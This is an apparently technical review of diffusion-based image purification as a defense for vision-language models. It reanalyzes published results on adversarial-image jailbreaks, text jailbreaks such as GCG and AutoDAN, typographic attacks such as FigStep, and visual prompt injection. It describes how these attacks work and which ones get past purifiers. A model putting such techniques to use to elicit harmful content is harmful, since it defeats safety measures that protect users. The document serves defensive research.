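At a noise level of 0.25, the purifier removed 20% of the increase for the 16/255 image and more than all of it for the 64/255 image. This is strange, because larger perturbations should be harder to remove if noise masks them or if denoising shrinks them by a constant factor. It is also odd that the purifier worked badly on the 16/255 image with little noise, well with more, and badly again with still more.

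These results may reflect the particular images more than purification itself. Each row of the table is a single attack image, and the three with a perturbation budget all started from the same picture of a panda. The study's small margins of error, mostly about one percentage point, come from repeating the text generation. They show that the difference between 37.5% and 49.8% is not due to chance in generating the text, but they don't measure how much it would change with a different starting image. If the purifier ran only once on each image at each level, an unlucky draw of noise could also explain one of the high rates.

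The optimization for the image without a limit started from random noise rather than a photograph, so the purifier had no original to restore. It had to turn the input into some other picture, and a return to the panda's baseline therefore can't mean that it recovered a clean image.

The study also did not test a purified version of the ordinary panda image. Purification changes a picture even when nobody has attacked it, and that change alone might raise or lower toxicity by a few points. The transfer tests suggest that differences of this size are common. With three of the images that Qi and colleagues had optimized against LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 wrote toxic continuations 29.7%, 30.8% and 31.5% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary panda. The purified rates below 34.8% are in the same range, so they are weak evidence that purification made the model safer than it was with the ordinary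 panda.

### Mostly swearing

The "any attribute" rate counts a swear word and a threat equally. Perspective API's separate scores for the 16/255 image show which kinds of toxic text remained after purification.

| Attribute | Panda, no attack | Attack image | Purified, noise 0.25 | Purified, noise 0.5 | Purified, noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 25.1% | 36.6% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 34.5% |
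| Identity attack | 2.7% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Severe toxicity | 1.5% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Threat | 2.0% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

At the two noise levels where purification did badly overall, profanity hardly fell. But purification removed 77% and 85% of the increase in identity attacks, which the image had been optimized to produce, and slightly more than 80% of the increase in severe toxicity at both levels. It therefore worked better on the most serious content than the overall rate suggests. The remaining effect was mainly that the model swore more than usual when asked to finish a sentence that invited swearing.

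### Toxic text and obeyed requests

The benchmark's toxicity score measures the tone of a text, not whether a jailbreak made the model do something it was trained to refuse. Calm, well-organized instructions for a crime can score close to zero, as can false medical advice written in the style of a health leaflet. A rude ending to a rude sentence scores high, even though nobody asked for anything dangerous.

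The prompts also differ. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models continue toxic text even when the image is clean. It also found that 71.4% of the prompts it took from this benchmark were explicitly toxic, compared with 1.5% to 4% in four benchmarks of harmful instructions. An image could make a model more likely to continue toxic text without making it much more likely to help with a crime, or the reverse.

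The adversarial text that Qi and colleagues optimized for comparison was about as effective as the 16/255 image on the toxicity benchmark but much weaker on the 40 instructions. On the benchmark, the text produced 54.8% toxic continuations and the image 53.6%. On the instructions, weighted by category as before, about 46% of the answers were harmful with the text and 67% with the image. For violence and crime, the text reduced compliance to 24.0%, half the rate with the ordinary panda, while the image raised it to 80.0%.

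Two attacks with nearly the same toxicity rate differed by more than 20 points in how often the model obeyed harmful instructions. The fall in toxicity from 53.6% to 37.5% after purification is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how many harmful requests the model would refuse.

The study's appendices have no purified results for the 40 instructions. They describe the purifier's settings, repeat the toxicity measurements on other models and add the 1,000 automatically rated prompts, again without purification. Qi and colleagues still write, in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2024, that DiffPure can neutralize their images and "prevent jailbreaking", citing the appendix. The toxicity results there don't support a claim that broad. Qi and colleagues are more careful about better-informed attackers, and say it is unknown whether DiffPure would withstand an adaptive attack.

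Papers on defenses have kept using toxicity as a stand-in for jailbreak success. *UniGuard* (2024), which tests its own defense against the same image attack, counts a jailbreak as successful if any toxicity attribute passes the threshold.

### Harmful instructions after purification

A later paper, *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, supplies part of the missing test. It introduces DiffCAP, a variant of DiffPure that chooses how much noise to add to each picture. DiffCAP adds noise in small steps and compares a vision encoder's output before and after each step. When the two outputs are nearly the same, it stops adding noise and uses a diffusion model to remove it. The idea is that the encoder's output changes little once the noise has overcome the perturbation.

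The researchers used Qi and colleagues' attack on MiniGPT-4, with a budget of 16/255, and counted how many of 40 harmful prompts led to an answer that broke the rules. The count was 16 with a clean image, 24 with the attack image, and 14 after purification.

The count of 16 in 40 agrees with the 40% in the 2023 hand ratings. The count of 24 for the attack image is less certain, because the paper's figures for the four categories add up to 27, which would be closer to the 67% that Qi and colleagues found. By either count, the improvement to 14 is probably too large to be chance. The difference between 14 and 16 is well within chance, so the test is not evidence that the purified image was safer than the clean one.

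Most of the improvement was in the crime category, where the number of harmful answers rose from 6 of 13 to 12 under attack and fell to 5 after purification. For disinformation, the attack had added only one harmful answer, so the purifier had little to undo.

This is better evidence than the toxicity rates because it concerns requests the model should have refused. But it is a small test of a different purifier on one early model, and the paper leaves a proper benchmark of jailbreak attacks to future work. The paper does include adaptive attacks on DiffCAP, but they were run on image captions and questions about pictures rather than on these prompts.

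### The baseline as the best possible result

After purification with DiffCAP, MiniGPT-4 still gave a harmful answer to 14 of the 40 prompts. The purification did not fail, because MiniGPT-4 also complied about 40% of the time when given an ordinary panda image. A purifier changes only the image, so at best it can restore the original panda and make the model treat the request as it would have without an attack.

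A purifier may score a few points lower if the picture it produces happens to make the model respond more cautiously. But it cannot detect a harmful request, because it never receives the text, and it cannot train the model to refuse one.

"Back to baseline" can therefore describe very different levels of safety. In the hand ratings, the 16/255 image led to harmful content in 67 of every 100 answers. Perfect purification would have prevented 27 of these and left 40, the number expected without a jailbreak image.

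The same defense would help more on a model that refuses more reliably. Attack images with a budget of 32/255 raised LLaVA's toxicity rate from 9.2% to 52.3%, so a perfect purifier would have prevented 82% of its toxic continuations. They raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 34.8% to 59.4%, so the same purifier would have prevented only 41% and left about a third of all continuations toxic. Qi and colleagues report purification only for MiniGPT-4.

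## Purification combined with safety training on noisy images

A purifier can at best restore the behavior a model shows with ordinary pictures, so doing better requires changing the model too. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (ICCV 2025) combines a light pass of DiffPure with safety training on noisy images and calls the combination DiffPure-VLM. Against attackers who ignored the purifier, it usually brought the rate of toxic text close to each trained model's rate with an unattacked picture. The training had already made that latter rate much lower.

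### Toxic text from plain noise

The researchers started with a picture that nobody had attacked. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 30 pixel levels out of 255 and ran the toxicity benchmark from the 2023 test. MiniGPT-4's rate rose from 34.8% to 44.1%. InternVL2, a newer and more capable open model, went from 50.5% to 57.2%, and LLaVA-1.5 from 57.7% to 60.1%. (This LLaVA is built on Vicuna, unlike the version in the 2023 test, which had a baseline of 9.2%.)

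Four newer models also became more toxic at every noise level tried. With noise of 70 pixel levels, toxicity rose from 36.8% to 46.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 45.4% to 48.5% for LLaMA-3.2-Vision. The increase was mostly in profanity. For MiniGPT-4 with noise of 30 levels, profanity rose by six points, while threats and identity attacks each rose by less than one point.

In the code published with *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, the toxicity test uses only one clean picture and one stored noisy copy of it, so the evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests. The baseline for MiniGPT-4 also matches the 2023 figures to the last digit on all seven measures, so the researchers evidently reused it. Perspective API's scoring may have changed since then, but that can't explain the whole increase. Some of the new MiniGPT-4 runs gave rates of about 38%, so a change in scoring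 probably shifted the rates by no more than three or four points.

The researchers suggest that noisy images are unfamiliar to models trained on clean ones, and that the models' safety training works less well on such images. This is plausible, but the inequality they offer in support implies the opposite. In their notation, L measures how far an answer is from a harmful target text. Under the inequality, noise increases L, which would mean a less harmful answer.

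### DiffPure alone on MiniGPT-4

The researchers then applied DiffPure to the three attack images from the 2023 test that were made under a perturbation budget. They used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and stopped adding noise at step 50 of 1,000 to preserve as much of the picture as possible. The rates of toxic continuations fell from 53.6% to 45.0%, from 59.4% to 45.5%, and from 67.2% to 44.5%.

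All three are close to the 44.1% for the noisy picture and about ten points above the 34.8% for the clean one. Purifying the noisy picture did not help either, as its rate was still 44.3%. At step 50, the purifier adds noise of about 22 pixel levels and then removes roughly that amount. A picture that already contains noise of 30 levels has about 37 after this addition, so the purifier probably leaves much of the noise behind.

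The serious content fell to about its normal level. For the 64/255 image, identity attacks dropped from 15.9% of continuations to 2.9%, compared with 2.7% for the clean image, and severe toxicity dropped from 12.2% to 2.4%. Profanity was still at 32.2%, seven percentage points above the clean image's rate.

### Whether the leftover perturbation is noise

The researchers conclude that DiffPure at this setting turns the perturbation into something close to Gaussian noise rather than removing it. To test this, they subtracted the clean image from the attacked and purified images and examined how the differences, called residuals, were distributed across the pixel values.

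One of their two measures is kurtosis, which shows how much of the spread comes from extreme values:

$$\text{Kurt}[X] = E\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

Here X is the residual at a pixel value, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and 1 for a pattern in which every value moves up or down by the same amount. The other measure, taken from a quantile plot, is the root-mean-square gap between the sorted residuals and the values a bell curve would give at the same ranks. The researchers called a residual Gaussian-like if its kurtosis was between 3 and 6 and its quantile gap was at most 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

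The table averages the supplement's figures over the three color channels. "Size" is the standard deviation of the residual in pixel levels.

| Perturbation budget | Size before | Size after step 50 | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after step 50 | Toxic continuations after step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 10 | 7 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 45.0% |
| 32/255 | 20 | 14 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 45.5% |
| 64/255 | 39 | 26 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 44.5% |

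Before purification, many values were at or near the limit of the budget, and afterward the histograms resembled a bell curve. The 64/255 image narrowly missed the criterion at step 50 and met it at step 100.

However, a residual can have a bell-shaped histogram without being random. The histogram shows how often each value occurs but not where in the picture, and an attack depends on the arrangement. Liu and colleagues relied on this when they trained purifiers, giving computed perturbations a Gaussian distribution while roughly preserving their pattern. The quantile threshold is also loose for small perturbations. The 16/255 perturbation had a gap of about 0.010, right at the limit, before any purification.

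The toxicity rates fit the noise explanation only for the largest perturbation. MiniGPT-4's rate was 38.5% with random noise of 15 pixel levels and 44.1% with noise of 30 levels. If the residuals acted like random noise, the 16/255 image, with a residual of only 7 levels, should have produced a rate below 38.5%, but the rate was 45.0%. The 32/255 image, with a residual of 14 levels, should have produced about 38% but produced 45.5%. Either part of the attack survived in these two images, or the purifier changed them in some other way that affects the model.

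A purified copy of the clean picture would help decide between these explanations, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports a result for one. If its rate were also around 45%, the purifier itself would be raising the toxicity. The ImageNet model works only at 256 by 256 pixels, and *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* says in its supplement that shrinking and enlarging pictures may leave artifacts. Resizing alone is unlikely to explain the ten points, because the 16/255 image was resized the same way at step 100 and had a rate of 37.6%.

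The researchers ran a second check inside MiniGPT-4's vision encoder. They compared its output for the purified picture with its output for the clean picture plus random noise of the same size as the residual. At every step they tried, the purified picture was more similar to the noisy one than the attacked picture was. This shows that purification moved the encoder's representation of the picture away from the attack, though some of the attack may have remained.

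### Why the 2023 and 2025 results differ

The 2023 test led to the conclusion that DiffPure returns toxicity to its normal level, but the 2025 paper reports that it doesn't. Both used the same attack images, the same model and nearly the same prompts. One reason for the disagreement is that the 2025 paper used step 50, which corresponds to a noise level √(1−α) of about 0.17, whereas the 2023 test used 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The supplement has results at two later steps, which bring the noise close to 0.5.

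| Perturbation budget | Attack image | Step 50 (noise 0.17) | Step 100 (noise 0.32) | Step 150 (noise 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 45.0% | 37.6% | 37.7% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 45.5% | 43.8% | 42.3% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 44.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% |

The results from the two years do agree for the 16/255 image. In both years, its rate was between 37% and 38% with enough noise, three points above the baseline, and stayed at 45% or more with little noise.

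The noise level does not explain the results for the other two images. At step 150 they were still at 42.3% and 44.1%, compared with 32.7% and 37.1% at the similar level of 0.5 in 2023. The biggest remaining difference is the diffusion model, so the same nominal noise level does not amount to the same treatment in both tests. The 2023 test used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a much wider range of pictures than ImageNet offers, and its compression step may remove some of the perturbation by itself.

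Chance may also play a part, because both studies have only one image per budget. For these images, DiffPure with a moderate amount of noise removed 70% to 100% of the attack's effect, depending on the image and the diffusion model. The claim that DiffPure merely leaves a noisy picture holds best for MiniGPT-4 at step 50. Without any extra training, InternVL2's rate fell from 65.0% under attack to 53.1% after purification, closer to its clean rate of 50.5% than to its noisy rate of 57.2%. LLaVA-1.5's rate fell from 66.0% to 58.5%, less than a point above its clean rate.

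### Safety training with added noise

The researchers' remedy is to train the model to behave well on the kind of picture that a light purifier produces. They assembled a dataset called Robust-VLGuard with three parts:

- 4,467 ordinary questions and tasks, to keep the model useful. They cover everyday photographs, general knowledge, charts and tables, spatial relations and longer writing. GPT-4V rewrote most of the answers, because the originals were often too short to train on.
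- 1,000 safety examples from VLGuard, in which the picture is related to the unsafe request.
- 1,000 safety examples in which it isn't. These came from a text-only collection, and the researchers paired half of them with random photographs.

The training data includes the unrelated pictures because attacks like the perturbed panda use an image whose subject has nothing to do with the request. VLGuard has no examples with unrelated pictures.

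During training, the researchers added Gaussian noise to images 70% of the time. They chose its standard deviation at random between 0.01 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 to 38 pixel levels, a range that includes all the residuals left at step 50. They trained only the vision encoder, through a small set of added weights, except in MiniGPT-4, where they also trained the layer that connects the encoder to the language model. Training took about three hours on one data-center GPU.

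They explain the benefit of noise with a standard approximation. If the noise η has standard deviation σ and is small, the average training error on noisy pictures is

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(I+\eta)\big] \approx L(I) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_I^2 L(I)\big)$$

where I is the clean picture and L now measures the error against the desired answer. The last term adds up how sharply the error curves in every direction around the picture. Training that lowers the left side therefore favors a model whose answers change smoothly as the pixels change. But the sum treats all directions alike, and there are many thousands of them. A single direction can remain steep with little effect on the total, and an attacker needs only one.

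After safety training on noisy images, plain noise made almost no difference to MiniGPT-4. Its rate was 16.0% with the clean picture and 16.5% with the noisy one. Under a 32/255 attack without a purifier, the rate was still 53.7%. The trained InternVL2 reached 70.6% under attack, compared with 65.0% for the untrained model.

The training changed the image encoder, not the language model. In LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, text-only requests never pass through the encoder, so these models should answer them exactly as before. The lower toxicity rates apply only when the user attaches an image. The 500 safety examples without an image also can't have taught these two models anything, unless the training program supplied a blank one.

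### What training and purification each contributed

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* tests three versions of each model: the original, one trained on VLGuard without noise, and one trained on Robust-VLGuard with noise. The table gives toxicity rates for all nine versions, with attacks at 32/255 and purification at step 50.

| Model | Training | Clean picture | Noisy picture | Attack image | Purified attack image |
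|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | none | 50.5% | 57.2% | 65.0% | 53.1% |
| InternVL2 | VLGuard | 27.7% | 39.9% | 72.3% | 35.7% |
| InternVL2 | Robust-VLGuard | 29.9% | 34.5% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 57.7% | 60.1% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VLGuard | 50.3% | 52.3% | 70.4% | 51.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Robust-VLGuard | 43.6% | 42.3% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | none | 34.8% | 44.1% | 59.4% | 45.5% |
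| MiniGPT-4 | VLGuard | 41.3% | 43.7% | 67.6% | 45.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Robust-VLGuard | 16.0% | 16.5% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Purification removed most of the attack's effect on almost every model version. The final rates are low mainly because the training had lowered the baseline. For InternVL2, training on Robust-VLGuard reduced the rate for the clean picture by 20.6 points and the rate for the purified attack image by 19.7 points. For LLaVA-1.5, the two reductions were 14.1 and 14.6 points. In these two models, the effects of training and purification added up, and the training would have helped an operator who never faced an attack about as much.

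MiniGPT-4 is the only model in which purification and safety training clearly helped each other. Training reduced its rate on clean images by 18.8 points and its rate on purified images by 31.9. Before training, the purified rate was 10.7 points higher than the clean rate, and afterward it was 2.4 points lower. The researchers had hoped for this result from a model that tolerates noise. Part of the 10.7-point gap may come from the reused 2023 baseline.

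It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the noise in the training. The VLGuard versions were trained without added noise, but also on different data, so comparing them with the Robust-VLGuard versions doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The other experiments varied the share of safety examples and the length of training, not the noise. The best hint comes from InternVL2. Its two trained versions were almost equally toxic with the clean picture, but adding noise to the picture raised the toxicity rate by 12.2 points in the VLGuard version and by 4.6 in the Robust-VLGuard version.

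The two kinds of training also affected the models' usefulness differently. MM-Vet is a benchmark of questions about pictures that test abilities such as recognizing objects, reading text and doing arithmetic. GPT-4 grades the answers.

| Model | Original score | After VLGuard | After Robust-VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 59.9 | 42.9 (−17.0) | 56.2 (−3.7) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.0 | 28.8 (−4.2) | 30.3 (−2.7) |
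| MiniGPT-4 | 26.7 | 17.5 (−9.2) | 26.9 (+0.2) |

The paper prints the first difference as −7.0, but the scores give −17.0. The correction favors the researchers' method, Robust-VLGuard, which brought InternVL2's toxicity to nearly the same low rate as VLGuard did but lost less than four points, far fewer than VLGuard. These scores are for the trained models on unpurified images, so they don't include the loss caused by the purifier.

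### Larger perturbations and later steps

The supplement repeats the test on the trained models with other perturbation budgets and at steps 100 and 150. With a budget of 16/255, purification at step 50 brought all three models back to within two points of their clean rates. At 64/255, it did so only for LLaVA-1.5. InternVL2 remained at 40.9%, eleven points above its clean rate, and MiniGPT-4 at 30.3%, almost twice its clean rate.

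The researchers therefore recommend step 100 as a compromise. At 64/255, it brought MiniGPT-4 down to 10.6%, but InternVL2 only to 35.7%, still almost six points too high. Step 150 did no better for InternVL2. As in the 2023 test, the researchers chose the recommended setting using the same images they used to measure its success.

Some rates after purification are well below the baseline. At step 150, the trained MiniGPT-4's rate was 12% or lower for all three attack images, compared with 16.0% for the clean picture. The change to the picture may itself explain this, as with the low rates in the 2023 test.

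Without a purifier, the trained InternVL2 produced toxic text 72.5% of the time at 16/255 but only 57.3% at 64/255, and LLaVA-1.5 also produced it slightly less often under the largest budget. A budget of 64/255 allows every image that 16/255 allows and many more, so the strongest possible attack can't get weaker as the budget grows. The optimization evidently missed stronger images, perhaps because it raises the probability of certain hateful sentences rather than toxicity in general. Some of the toxicity rates under attack therefore understate the worst case, even without a purifier.

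### Comparison with JailGuard

The researchers also compared DiffPure with *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a defense based on the observation that attacks are more fragile than ordinary requests. JailGuard makes up to eight altered copies of an input, for instance by flipping, blurring or partly covering a picture, and collects the model's answer to each. If the answers differ by more than a set threshold, it flags the input as an attack.

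Zhang and colleagues report that JailGuard correctly classified 82.9% of the image inputs in a collection of 11,000 text and image inputs with 15 types of attack. Using four copies instead of eight reduced the accuracy only slightly. They caution that the settings depend on the model and may not suit new attacks.

The comparison used LLaVA-1.5 and a 32/255 attack image. With the VLGuard version, the attack produced toxic text 70.4% of the time, which JailGuard reduced to 52.1% and DiffPure to 51.1%. With the Robust-VLGuard version, the rate fell from 62.5% to 48.9% with JailGuard and to 43.9% with DiffPure. DiffPure's one-point advantage over JailGuard on the VLGuard version is too small to count, and its five-point advantage on the Robust-VLGuard version is moderate.

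DiffPure's advantage is clearer in the serious categories. In the VLGuard version, identity attacks fell from 21.3% to 12.5% with JailGuard and to 3.4% with DiffPure, about the level for a clean picture. This suggests that JailGuard let the attack image through part of the time, with its full effect, whereas DiffPure weakened it every time. But the overall rates are a poor test of a detector because they depend on how the researchers treated flagged requests, which the paper doesn't explain. A detector that recognized the image every time could bring toxicity to zero by blocking every request.

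### Attacks that ignored the purifier

None of these attacks took the purifier into account. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* defines the attacker's problem as

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(I+\delta,\,T),\; T^{\text{target}}\big)$$

where f_θ is the multimodal model, T the user's text and T^target the harmful text that the attacker wants. The purifier does not appear in the formula. The published code confirms this. The attack script receives a model and a perturbation budget, and a separate script later purifies the finished image.

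The script can attack a trained model directly, so the high rates under attack in the table probably reflect grey-box attackers who knew about the training. The low rates after purification apply only to such attackers.

The combined defense would probably do worse against an adaptive attacker. Noise training prepares a model for residuals that resemble random noise, and the perturbations in these tests left such residuals because nobody had designed them to survive purification. An attacker who optimized through the purifier would look for perturbations that leave other kinds of residuals, and the trained models remain easy to steer when a perturbation reaches them. At step 50, the purifier can also do little to shrink such a perturbation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on compression, robustness against an attacker who knew the purifier's random numbers almost vanished at low noise and grew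 as t* increased.

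## Harmful requests that purification leaves in place

Many jailbreaks contain no perturbation for a purifier to remove. A user can word a request so that the model complies, type the request into a picture, or attach a picture that makes the request look legitimate. In the most direct test so far, DiffPure had almost no effect on jailbreaks in the text. The evidence for the two kinds of picture is mostly indirect, but it suggests that purification does little against them too.

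### The argument and its premises

The argument that a purifier can't stop such requests has three premises:

1. A purifier changes only the pixels of the uploaded picture.
2. It is built to preserve what the picture shows, including any legible words.
3. A request can be harmful because of the user's text, the words in the picture or the picture's subject, without any perturbation.

If all three are true, the model receives the same harmful request after purification as before.

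The first premise is true because the user's text goes straight to the model. A purified image could still make the model slightly more or less cautious, as plain noise did in the toxicity tests.

Strong noise can make small writing illegible, which is an exception to the second premise. Black letters on a white page differ from the background by 255 steps. At t* = 0.15, DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of about 66 steps, so even a single pixel usually remains recognizable as black or white. At t* = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 435 steps. Averaging over the 100 pixel values of a thick stroke reduces this to 44 steps, so the stroke still stands out, but averaging over the ten values of a thin stroke reduces it only to 138, which makes the stroke hard to tell from the page.

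Resizing also degrades small text. The purifier in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* first shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, so a letter 12 pixels high on a 1,024-pixel page becomes 3 pixels high. A diffusion model trained on photographs may also redraw letters badly. But the loss of small text protects an operator very little, because an attacker can make the letters larger. Honest users who upload receipts and forms are the most likely to lose their text.

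A picture's subject is even harder for purification to remove than large letters. In Nie and colleagues' tests on faces, even glasses stayed recognizable at t* = 0.5.

The third premise is easy to confirm because researchers have built working attacks of all three kinds. However, the conclusion is only about what the model receives, not how it responds. A model that refuses the request without a purifier will usually refuse it with one.

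The argument also explains why purification can work perfectly when the attack depends entirely on the perturbation. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DiffPure on visual prompt injection, in which a perturbed image makes a model produce an output chosen by the attacker. The attacks had five goals, such as leaking private information or denying service. Without a defense, they succeeded 90.5% of the time on Qwen2-VL, 99.1% on Phi-3-Vision and 99.6% on LLaVA-1.5. DiffPure reduced the success rate to 0% for every model and goal.

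In those attacks, only the perturbation prompted the model to produce the attacker's output, so nothing prompted that output once the perturbation stopped working. In a jailbreak, the user's request for harmful content remains after the image is purified.

### Jailbreaks in the text prompt

In *BlueSuffix*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested DiffPure against attacks that change the image, the text or both. They ran the tests on three open models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives attack success rates without and with DiffPure.

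| Attack | What it changes | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA | picture | 57.5% → 42.5% | 47.5% → 40.0% | 42.5% → 37.5% | 2.5–10% → 0% |
| ImgJP | picture | 75% → 45% | 66% → 41% | 45% → 32% | 8% → 4% |
| GCG | text | 60% → 59% | 46% → 44% | 58% → 58% | 7% → 7% |
| AutoDAN | text | 80% → 80% | 59% → 58% | 60% → 61% | 8% → 7% |
| BAP | both | 61.0% → 32.5% | 62.3% → 22.8% | 58.5% → 25.3% | 41% → 1–3% |

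GCG adds an optimized string of characters to the request, and AutoDAN searches for fluent wording that gets past the model's training. DiffPure changed none of their success rates by more than two percentage points. Each rate comes from only 100 prompts, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. These results support the first premise and show no sign that the purified image affects the attacks indirectly.

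Defenses that changed the text did much better. A safety prompt, a short optimized text that the operator adds to the model's instructions, reduced AutoDAN's success on LLaVA from 80% to 27%. Adding DiffPure lowered it only slightly further, to 25%.

DiffPure lowered the success rates of both image attacks, but on the open models the rates never came close to zero. VAA, Qi and colleagues' attack, was tested on their 40 harmful instructions, and MiniGPT-4 still gave harmful answers to 40% of them after purification. Qi and colleagues had measured the same rate with an ordinary panda picture, although they rated the answers by hand. DiffPure may therefore have removed nearly all of the attack's effect, even though the rate fell by only 7.5 points. The comparison gives no rate for the ImgJP prompts with a clean picture, so the remaining 45% on LLaVA could come from a surviving perturbation or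 from the model's usual behavior.

It is unclear which purifier produced these numbers. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe the DiffPure baseline as a denoiser fine-tuned from CLIP's image encoder on pairs of clean and attacked images. This differs from the original method, which involves no training on attacks, and CLIP's encoder isn't a diffusion model. Yet they write that the image purifier in their own defense uses the diffusion model released with DiffPure. If the baseline was a different denoiser, its results on image attacks may not apply to DiffPure. The results on text attacks are safer to generalize, because neither version changes the prompt.

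### Instructions written in the picture

FigStep turns a request into a picture of text, which is a different threat from a perturbation. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports how often ten models refused under several kinds of attack. The table shows five of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Perturbed pictures | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
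| GPT-4o | 100% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.5% | 91.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 99.5% | 83.0% | 38.0% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 92.5% | 43.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 96.5% | 43.5% | 22.5% |
| Average of ten models | 98.8% | 83.1% | 63.1% |

Even a perfect purifier could have prevented very little here, since the models already refused almost 99% of the requests that came with perturbed pictures. They failed to refuse 37% of the FigStep requests, and perfect purification would have left those pictures readable. The comparison probably understates the danger of perturbations, because nobody outside the companies could compute perturbations directly on the closed models. Also, a failure to refuse can still produce a harmless answer.

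Models from 2025 were still vulnerable to written instructions, but to very different degrees. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, did what the user wanted and gave some detail. FigStep succeeded 4.2% of the time on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 15.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among open models, it succeeded 30.9% of the time on Qwen3-VL and 51.3% on GLM-4.1V. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models.

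Jia and colleagues also compared 15 defenses, but DiffPure was not one of them. The closest was CIDER, a detector introduced in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). CIDER cleans the picture with a diffusion-based denoiser and measures how much this shifts the picture's meaning relative to the user's text. If the shift exceeds a threshold, the system refuses to answer.

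On GPT-4o, CIDER reduced FigStep's success rate only from 9.7% to 9.2%. This is expected, because denoising a page of large letters hardly changes its meaning. AdaShield, which adds defensive instructions to the prompt, reduced the rate to 1.3%.

CIDER lowered the success rate of CS-DJ, an attack that distracts the model with crowded composite pictures, from 23.0% to 3.2%, even though the attack doesn't depend on a perturbation. CIDER is a detector, so it can reject a picture that a purifier would only clean and pass on, and the argument about purifiers doesn't apply to it. It may also have rejected these pictures because denoising changes crowded images a lot. Zhao and colleagues criticize CIDER for making models less useful on harmless inputs.

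A more direct defense is to transcribe the words in the picture and screen them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blind, Not Weak* with guards, separate classifiers that screen requests before the main model answers. Text-only guards blocked none of the harmful requests presented as pictures, but blocked between 67% and 90% when Qwen2.5-VL first transcribed the pictures.

The transcription also made the guards block more harmless requests. LlamaGuard-3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the attacks and 9 points more of the harmless requests. For WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points. The harmless requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the guards would probably block a smaller share of ordinary users' harmless requests.

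Closing this route did not make the system much safer overall. The researchers tried eleven ways of disguising each request, some as text and some as pictures, and counted the request as successful if any of them worked. Without a defense, 89% of requests succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL and 94% on InternVL3. The best combination of a guard with transcription and decoding still let through 68% and 70%, respectively. Screening the text a second time, before decoding, lowered this to between 43% and 69%, depending on the guard and model, but most guards then blocked over 80% of the harmless requests.

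A defense that changes how the model processes the request doesn't need to read the picture separately. *TraceRouter++* (2026) reports that its defense, which works this way, stopped 99.4% of FigStep attempts on LLaVA-1.5. Two earlier defenses, Immune and SafePTR, stopped 95.8% and 98.4%. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so these figures don't show how well the defense would work on a current model.

### Pictures whose subject supports the request

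MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful questions with related pictures, which can be generated scenes, typed key words or a combination of the two. In Jia and colleagues' tests, attacks of this type succeeded 2.9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, 5.1% on GPT-5, 24.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.4% on Doubao-Seed, a commercial model from ByteDance. They worked better than FigStep on the last two models.

Zhao and colleagues tested BlueSuffix on the questions from MM-SafetyBench but attacked with BAP, which perturbs the picture and rewrites the text. The fall in BAP's success after purification therefore can't show that DiffPure helps against a picture with a harmful subject.

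HADES is more useful for separating the effects because it builds its pictures in stages. It starts with a generated picture on the harmful theme, then adds typed words, and finally a perturbation. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) gives attack success rates after each stage for two open models that reason step by step before answering. The table averages these rates across the five categories of harm.

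| Model | Generated picture | With typed words | With words and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 65.3% | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 16.8% | 28.5% | 31.2% |

A purifier that removed only the perturbation would return each model's rate to its value in the middle column, lowering R1-Onevision's by half a point and LLaVA-CoT's by less than three points. On LLaVA-CoT, typed words added nearly twelve points, much more than the perturbation did.

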